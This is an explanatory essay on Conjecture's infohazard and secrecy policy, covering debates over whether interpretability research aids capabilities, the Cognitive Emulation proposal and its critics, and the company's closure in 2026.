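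Casper's advice contradicts Conjecture's approach, which was to have staff start a secret project to find out how dangerous an idea was. His rule avoids the burden of secrecy, but it requires knowing that a project is dangerous before starting it, and Conjecture thought people usually didn't know this in advance.

One commenter quoted another writer's argument that the harm done by secrecy depends on how interpretability will be solved. A small closed group might manage it if it takes one great insight, but secrecy would be very harmful if progress comes from good software that thousands of people use, complain about and improve. The quoted writer preferred a world in which capabilities were six months further on but everyone could easily inspect their models. The development of sparse autoencoders is closer to the second case, because several teams tested the method on different models and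 found different faults in it.

H3, or "Hungry Hungry Hippos", a network design published in December 2022, prompted part of the discussion. In an ordinary transformer, doubling the length of the text means that attention, which relates each word to the others, takes about four times as much computation. With H3, the computation only slightly more than doubles. *Interpretability externalities case study* explained that H3's designers had drawn on Anthropic's published research into how transformers learn from examples in their input. A second design, Hyena, built on H3 and cited the same research.

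This shows that people who design networks read interpretability research and use it. A commenter who had helped start the wider debate replied that, as far as he knew, no advance of this kind had improved the best models. Another answered that interpretability had produced just as little for alignment. The only example this second commenter could think of was a technique for steering a model by adding a chosen direction to its internal activity, although others in the thread then suggested similar ones.

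Later evidence makes it hard to maintain that understanding networks has no effect on capabilities. According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, years of studying attention mechanisms have led to many fundamental improvements in models, though much of that study was informal analysis by people trying to improve models, which differs from the work that safety researchers were debating. The case for publishing sparse autoencoders rests on what that particular method did, and a different insight into how networks work might have justified Conjecture's caution.

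### Cognitive emulation

In February 2023, Conjecture published *Cognitive Emulation*, which described its main research plan, after review under the infohazard policy and comments from outside reviewers. The company wrote that it would not share much technical detail for now because most other developers were racing to build AI that was as powerful and general as possible.

Conjecture did explain the general idea behind its research. Developers usually make a model more capable by adding computing power to a system that nobody understands. Conjecture called computation that nobody understands "Magic", and wanted to use as little of it as possible and keep track of where it remained. It proposed building systems from simpler parts that reason in human-like steps, so that a system would be good at chess for the same reasons a human is. Developers could then predict what the system could do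 and keep its abilities within the human range. As a test, a user should be able to replace the humans in an organisation with these systems without drastically changing how the organisation behaves.

Conjecture admitted that its approach was a slower route to AGI and would not stop a malicious user. It claimed no credit for the ideas and said its contribution was to take them seriously and put them together.

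Two weeks later, in *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal* (2023), Orpheus16, NicholasKees and a colleague listed what they would need to know to evaluate the proposal. They asked which existing techniques it would build on, what a typical experiment would look like, and how Conjecture meant to reduce the "Magic". They also asked whether the approach could compete with ordinary AI development unless governments restricted the latter. Another concern was that understanding an AI system might not be enough to predict what it could do after further learning. Someone who completely understood a two-year-old's brain would know what the child could do now, but not necessarily what the same person could do at 30.

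The questions came with an acknowledgement that some answers might be infohazards. Leahy called them great questions and promised a follow-up post within a couple of weeks. Long afterwards another reader asked whether Conjecture still planned to answer, and received no reply in the thread. In December 2024 the company did publish a roadmap for what it now called "cognitive software", so it had not entirely stopped explaining its work in public.

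Conjecture could have answered some of the questions without helping anyone train a network faster, such as how many researchers would work on the plan and whether it depended on government action. Secrecy may not have been the reason it didn't answer, since small companies often fail to write the posts they promise. But readers could not tell whether Conjecture had refused to answer a question or had forgotten it.

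*A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* argued that if the company had to keep the system closed for safety, everyone else would have to trust its claim that the system was safe, as they already did with other companies' closed models. News that a new design worked might also be enough to make rivals copy it without the precautions. EleutherAI's members had applied the same reasoning to GPT-3, and it suggests that Conjecture would eventually have had to hide its success as well as its methods.

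The plan also made the company's work less useful to others. One reader who followed Conjecture's research expected much less from it after the change, arguing that a small group helps the field by producing parts that others can use, such as Conjecture's interpretability work. The reader thought cognitive emulation would matter only if Conjecture itself was extraordinarily successful. Another reader replied that a proposal unlike the others was valuable because nobody knew how to solve alignment. Both may be right, but a risky plan like this leaves little for others to use if it fails and its details stay private.

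From outside, a company hiding a powerful discovery looks much like one hiding a failed one, or nothing at all. Someone who thought in 2023 that there was a 30% chance of a valuable secret at Conjecture would have had no reason to change that estimate just because the company stayed quiet. Millidge complained about the lack of feedback inside the company, and outsiders had the same problem. Conjecture's later history is slightly informative, because a business that had found a much better way to build AI would probably have prospered.

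### Whether other organisations followed

Conjecture wanted others to adopt its policy, since one small company's secrecy would do little while larger ones kept publishing. By its own account, as of November 2022 it knew of only one organization that had adopted it, and that one had done so privately. Leahy and colleagues added that releases of ever more capable models continued "with no signs of slowing down", and that the company's coordination efforts had not slowed progress on capabilities relative to safety.

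Unsurprisingly, four months were too few. MIRI had also made non-disclosure its default in 2018, so Conjecture presumably meant that nobody else had published comparable rules. But there is little later evidence of influence either. In the 2023 debate on interpretability, Lucius complained that organisations had little infrastructure for sharing research securely with each other, and he did not mention Conjecture's private level as a model.

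An Anthropic employee explained on LessWrong that the company did not treat any area of research as automatically safe to publish. It weighed each release's expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and had a formal infohazard review for difficult cases. A reader observed that this procedure was much less public than Conjecture's. It addresses the same main concern, but there is no sign that Anthropic took it from Conjecture, and Anthropic still published more interpretability research than anyone else.

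Cottier had expected the leading developers to become more secretive anyway, to keep their lead, protect valuable intellectual property, avoid the attention of regulators and reduce misuse. He gave a 70% chance that, in each year until transformative AI arrived, the top three would be more closed on average than they were in 2022. If those were their reasons, the industry would have moved towards Conjecture's practice without anyone being persuaded by its arguments.

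### The end of Conjecture

When Conjecture began building products in late 2022, Ben Pace replied to Leahy and colleagues that this might be the beginning of the end. He guessed that the company would need three to five years of focused effort to become clearly profitable and would lose its focus on alignment in the meantime. Conjecture did not respond to either guess in the thread, but it had already said that its products would not require models beyond the state of the art.

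The company lasted a little over three more years. According to Wikipedia's article on Connor Leahy, he announced its end in a March 2026 retrospective and joined ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI. He had previously advised the group. ControlAI's page on Leahy gives his title as US executive director and lists briefings to the governments of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and Singapore. His work is now almost entirely public persuasion and involves little secrecy about research.

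Conjecture's website became outdated. In June 2026, its *Our Story* page still described a dedicated team building language models and cognitive emulation, and the newest article it listed was the roadmap from December 2024. The infohazard policy was still online in September 2025. Conjecture does not seem to have announced that it had withdrawn the policy or said how strictly staff were following it by then.

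The policy had no provision for closing the company. It allowed Conjecture to make a secret project public only if every member agreed and most of the trusted outsiders approved. Once the members had left for other employers, unanimous agreement would have been harder to get, and nobody would have been responsible for seeking it. Former staff had also signed confidentiality agreements. Any useful alignment results still in the secret folders may therefore stay there by default, even though any capabilities secrets in those folders are probably out of date. A rule that secrets expire after a fixed time unless someone renews them would have avoided this.

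### The same reason at the frontier

Anthropic's case-by-case review guards against the same harm as Conjecture's policy, but Anthropic has more to gain commercially from secrecy. Conjecture had promised to stay behind the frontier, so hiding a faster training method brought it little commercial benefit. Anthropic competes directly with the other leading developers, so withholding a result for safety would also protect its market position. The safety reason may be entirely sincere, but an outsider who sees only that nothing was published cannot tell which motive was stronger.

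An independent evaluator could provide a check that Conjecture never had. If its staff saw the evidence before a company withheld it, they could tell the public that something important was missing and what they had concluded from the evidence. Conjecture's outside reviewers would have seen a secret only when the people who knew it already wanted to publish it.

Such an evaluator would still have to persuade people that AGI is close without describing the latest advances, a difficulty raised by a reader of the 2022 policy. Governments would have to act on its conclusions without seeing the best evidence for them.
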